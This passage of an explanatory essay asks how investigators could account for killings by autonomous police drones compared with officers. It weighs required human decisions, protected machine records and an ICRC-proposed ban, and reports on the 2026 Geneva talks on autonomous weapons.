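Giving the officer a recorder accounts for the 30, and letting the machine decide accounts for only the 20. Without a good record, letting the machine decide reduces the number of killings investigators can explain from 30 to 10.

The comparison therefore depends on how often good records reach investigators. If *p* is the share of killings for which investigators get a good record, they could explain 30 + 30*p* of every 100 human shootings and 10 + 70*p* of every 100 autonomous killings. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5. If investigators get good records for 90% of killings, they can explain 57 of every 100 human shootings and 73 of every 100 autonomous killings. If they get them for 30%, the figures are 39 and 31.

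In practice *p* would differ between officers and drones. A drone that can't fire unless its recorder is working might leave a good record more often than officers who forget to switch on their cameras, while an explosive drone with no radio link might do so much less often. Nobody has the data to replace these numbers with real ones. But as long as investigators learn more from a machine than from a human when the record is good, and less when it is poor, the advantage will switch at some value of *p*.

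Supporters of per-decision control can make the opposite mistake by comparing an officer who testifies at an inquest with a munition that destroyed its own memory. This comparison is just as unfair, because the first response to a missing record should be to require better recording rather than a human decision.

### When both have a good record

Suppose the investigator has equally detailed, excellent records of both the officer's shooting and the drone's. She can rerun the drone's decision with the phone removed, or run its software on thousands of other scenes. She couldn't do either with the officer, even with a better body camera. The drone's advantage disappears if she can't get a working copy of its software.

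An investigator can question an officer who has shot someone, but not a machine. This advantage is limited, because after an autonomous killing she could still question the commander, the engineers and whoever approved the threshold. She would lose only one witness, the shooter, though he is the one who could tell her why he shot this particular man. But he might refuse to answer, as Charlie 2 did, or sincerely give the wrong reason.

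The officer is such an important witness partly because the honest belief test makes his state of mind legally relevant. Without such a belief to examine, the investigator might find it easier to show that the state had violated the man's right to life, but prosecutors would find it harder to convict anyone of murder.

Finally, a court can punish the officer. The threat of punishment may make him say less, though prosecutors can sometimes use it to get evidence, for example by offering him a lighter sentence if he testifies against his superiors. But people mostly want punishment for reasons other than evidence. The family may feel they are owed it, and it may make other officers more careful.

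Requiring a human to take each lethal decision is therefore easier to defend as a way to keep someone answerable for a death than as a way to find out how it happened. Even the argument from responsibility is weaker in countries that rarely convict officers.

### A human decides and a machine records

States could require both a human decision and a machine record. At the roadblock, an officer would watch the drone's video and decide whether to shoot. The system would store the images on his screen, any accompanying alerts, the radio traffic, and when he pressed each control. Afterwards, he would give a short account before reviewing the footage.

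The police could also film the officer's eyes. In the Vincennes case, investigators knew what data was available to the captain but not how much of it he looked at. At Tempe, a camera in the cabin let investigators time the operator's last glance away from the road, so this sort of recording is practical. It could show whether the officer had looked at the man's hand, though not what he was thinking.

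Requiring a human to take each lethal decision would give an investigator most of the evidence she could get from either a human or a machine. She could question the officer, check his answers against the recordings, and rerun the software to see whether it had given him a false alert. She would lose only the ability to rerun the decision to kill. But an officer who merely approves whatever the machine proposes may add little evidence beyond a record of when he pressed the button.

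The main drawback of requiring a human to take each lethal decision is delay. Singapore told the Geneva group that constant human control would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to requiring a human decision for every incoming missile, but it is much weaker at a roadblock, because the drone can back away while the officer looks more closely.

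In policing, the hardest case for requiring a human decision is probably a gunman who is already firing into a crowd. Software might identify him in half a second, but an officer might need several seconds to be sure, and people could die in that time. A police force that accepts this delay would be risking those lives to protect people whom the software might kill by mistake. It would also need a reliable radio link and enough trained officers that nobody has to watch 20 drones at once.

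### Autonomy with a protected record

A more permissive rule would let the drone choose whom to shoot, as long as a record survived and someone independent held it. The drone would be able to fire only while its recorder was running and an outside watchdog was receiving the codes that protect its log. The manufacturer would have to give the watchdog a working copy of each new version of the software before the police used it. After a death, the police would have to hand over the drone and its images within hours.

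The investigator could then rerun the decision and search for the same fault in the rest of the fleet. If the rule also covered paperwork, she could see who had approved the threshold and which test results they had read. But she would have nobody to ask why this man was killed, and perhaps nobody to prosecute.

The rule would exclude weapons that destroy themselves before sending their records, and companies that refuse to let investigators run their software. Enforcing it would also require a watchdog with its own engineers and testing equipment, which many countries don't have. A state that already hides footage of police shootings is unlikely to create a strong watchdog.

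Storage would limit what the watchdog could keep. At 670 GB an hour, a fleet of 300 drones flying eight hours a day would produce

300 × 8 × 0.67 ≈ 1,600 terabytes

of raw images every day. The police would have to discard most of this and keep only the minutes around each shot and each near miss. They would choose near misses mainly by looking for high scores in the log, so they would probably throw away the images of people whom the software had failed to detect.

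The rule also couldn't make an unlawful killing lawful, since a complete record might show only that the drone had followed a policy the police should never have approved. If the recorder failed despite the lock, nobody would find out until the man was dead.

### A ban on autonomous force against people

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed prohibiting any autonomous weapon that people trigger by being present, coming close or making contact, and any whose target profile (the description its software looks for) represents a person. The proposal would still allow autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

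A ban would help investigators mainly by simplifying the question of lawfulness. Once an investigator had shown that the drone selected the man as a target, its use would be illegal whether he was holding a phone or a gun. An officer who knowingly switched on its autonomous mode would break the rule by that act alone, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that he had foreseen this particular mistake. This would close much of the responsibility gap. The case would no longer depend on why the drone fired, though the investigator would still want to know.

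Anyone who accused the police of breaking the ban would first have to prove that the drone had chosen the target. Changing one setting might switch the same drone from letting an officer select targets to selecting them itself, and police who had broken the ban would have a strong reason to claim that an officer had made the decision. This difficulty already exists in war. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Enforcing either a ban or a requirement that a human take each decision would therefore require trustworthy records.

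Weapons meant for objects would also still kill people. The Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the battery killed the aircraft's two crew. The roadblock drone's manufacturer might even claim that its product targets firearms, not people. That claim would probably fail under the ICRC's wording, because the drone fires only when somebody is holding a firearm, but a court might have to decide.

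If autonomous weapons could save lives by being faster or more accurate than officers, a ban would prevent that. Nobody has shown that they would save lives in policing. Manufacturers could still test their software in simulations, but these don't reliably predict how frightened people behave around an armed drone.

The difficulty of investigating autonomous killings is a weak reason on its own for a ban, since engineers might one day build a drone whose reasons for firing are easier to establish than an officer's. The ICRC has other reasons. It thinks that police who used anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably break the limits that human rights law puts on force, and it warns that states and armed groups could acquire or modify these weapons and use them to commit abuses.

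Some opponents would want a ban even if every autonomous killing left a perfect record. They think a machine can't understand what it means to take a life, so letting it choose whom to kill is an affront to the victim's dignity. Heyns and Human Rights Watch have both made versions of this argument. A sceptic could reply that a man shot by a panicking officer, or bombed by a crew who never saw him, isn't obviously treated with more dignity.

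### The text that states agreed in Geneva

No treaty contains any of these three rules. States have mostly discussed them in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to states the following week. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said it included a requirement for "control and human judgment", so that use of the weapons complies with the law that applies in armed conflict.

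This is much less than human control over each decision. Italy noted that people may exercise the control directly or indirectly. Canada had said during the negotiations that they might do so before or during an attack. Israel objected to the earlier phrase "human judgment and control" because some readers might think it required a person to control the weapon throughout its operation. Israel preferred to count the judgments people make when they design the weapon, plan its mission and switch it on.

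Even the ICRC told the group that the laws of war don't necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself, only control of its effects in a specific attack. Bangladesh warned that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural". According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record shortly before the report's adoption that it understood the text not to require constant direct human control. An army could therefore argue that it had complied because an officer had set the weapon's limits hours before it killed anyone.

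The text on records became weaker during the final week. According to the ICRC, paragraph 36 of the July draft dealt with human judgment and control, and paragraph 39(c) required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some of the numbering changed in later versions. On 2 September, Mexico welcomed the references to predictability, explainability and traceability (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026). The next day, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some states didn't accept such words as agreed terms in the laws of war. He tried to keep them by explaining more precisely what they meant.

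The final version contains none of the four, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The organisation blames a group of states, including Russia and the United States, for demanding changes to passages that had broad support. It says the group of experts also dropped the draft's mentions of ethics and of how the weapons are designed and developed. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

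The chair's summary retains only a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". This would help an investigator much less than traceability, because a commander can understand in advance what a weapon will probably do without keeping any record of what it did. France later listed subjects that experts still had to work on, including how to implement accountability in practice and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission.

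The report's definition of an autonomous weapon wouldn't help her establish who had made a decision either. Before its adoption, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A drone with an autonomous mode could therefore count as an autonomous weapon even on a day when an officer chose every target.

### The November conference

The final report went to a conference of the treaty's members in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had called for much faster progress, with a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The ICRC also wanted states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027.

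Human Rights Watch wants that instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to mention human rights law, but it was willing to leave both for later. In its 1 September statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it urged states to adopt the existing draft, which includes provisions on human control, traceability and accountability.

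Russia told the other states in September that existing law already covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It agreed that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, but said each state should decide how to exercise it. Under that approach, an investigator would have to apply the standard of human control chosen by the state under suspicion.

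The United States praised the report's explanation of control and human judgment, but wanted several more years of work on how the existing laws of war apply. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they implement those laws. These exchanges might show whether an army generally keeps decision logs, but they wouldn't entitle anybody to see the log of a particular killing.

By early September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the treaty's 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

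The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A News reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity to begin negotiating binding rules immediately. It pointed out that the month before, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

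This process concerns armed conflict. The conference's president said that the coming work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit or regulate under the laws of war. Even a strong protocol might therefore not cover a police drone at a roadblock. In December 2023, the General Assembly affirmed that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons, but its resolutions don't bind states as a treaty does.

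A government that wants to buy armed drones for its police must already respect the right to life. Its parliament could also require an officer to make each decision to shoot, or an independent body to hold the records, without waiting for the Geneva group to finish in 2028.
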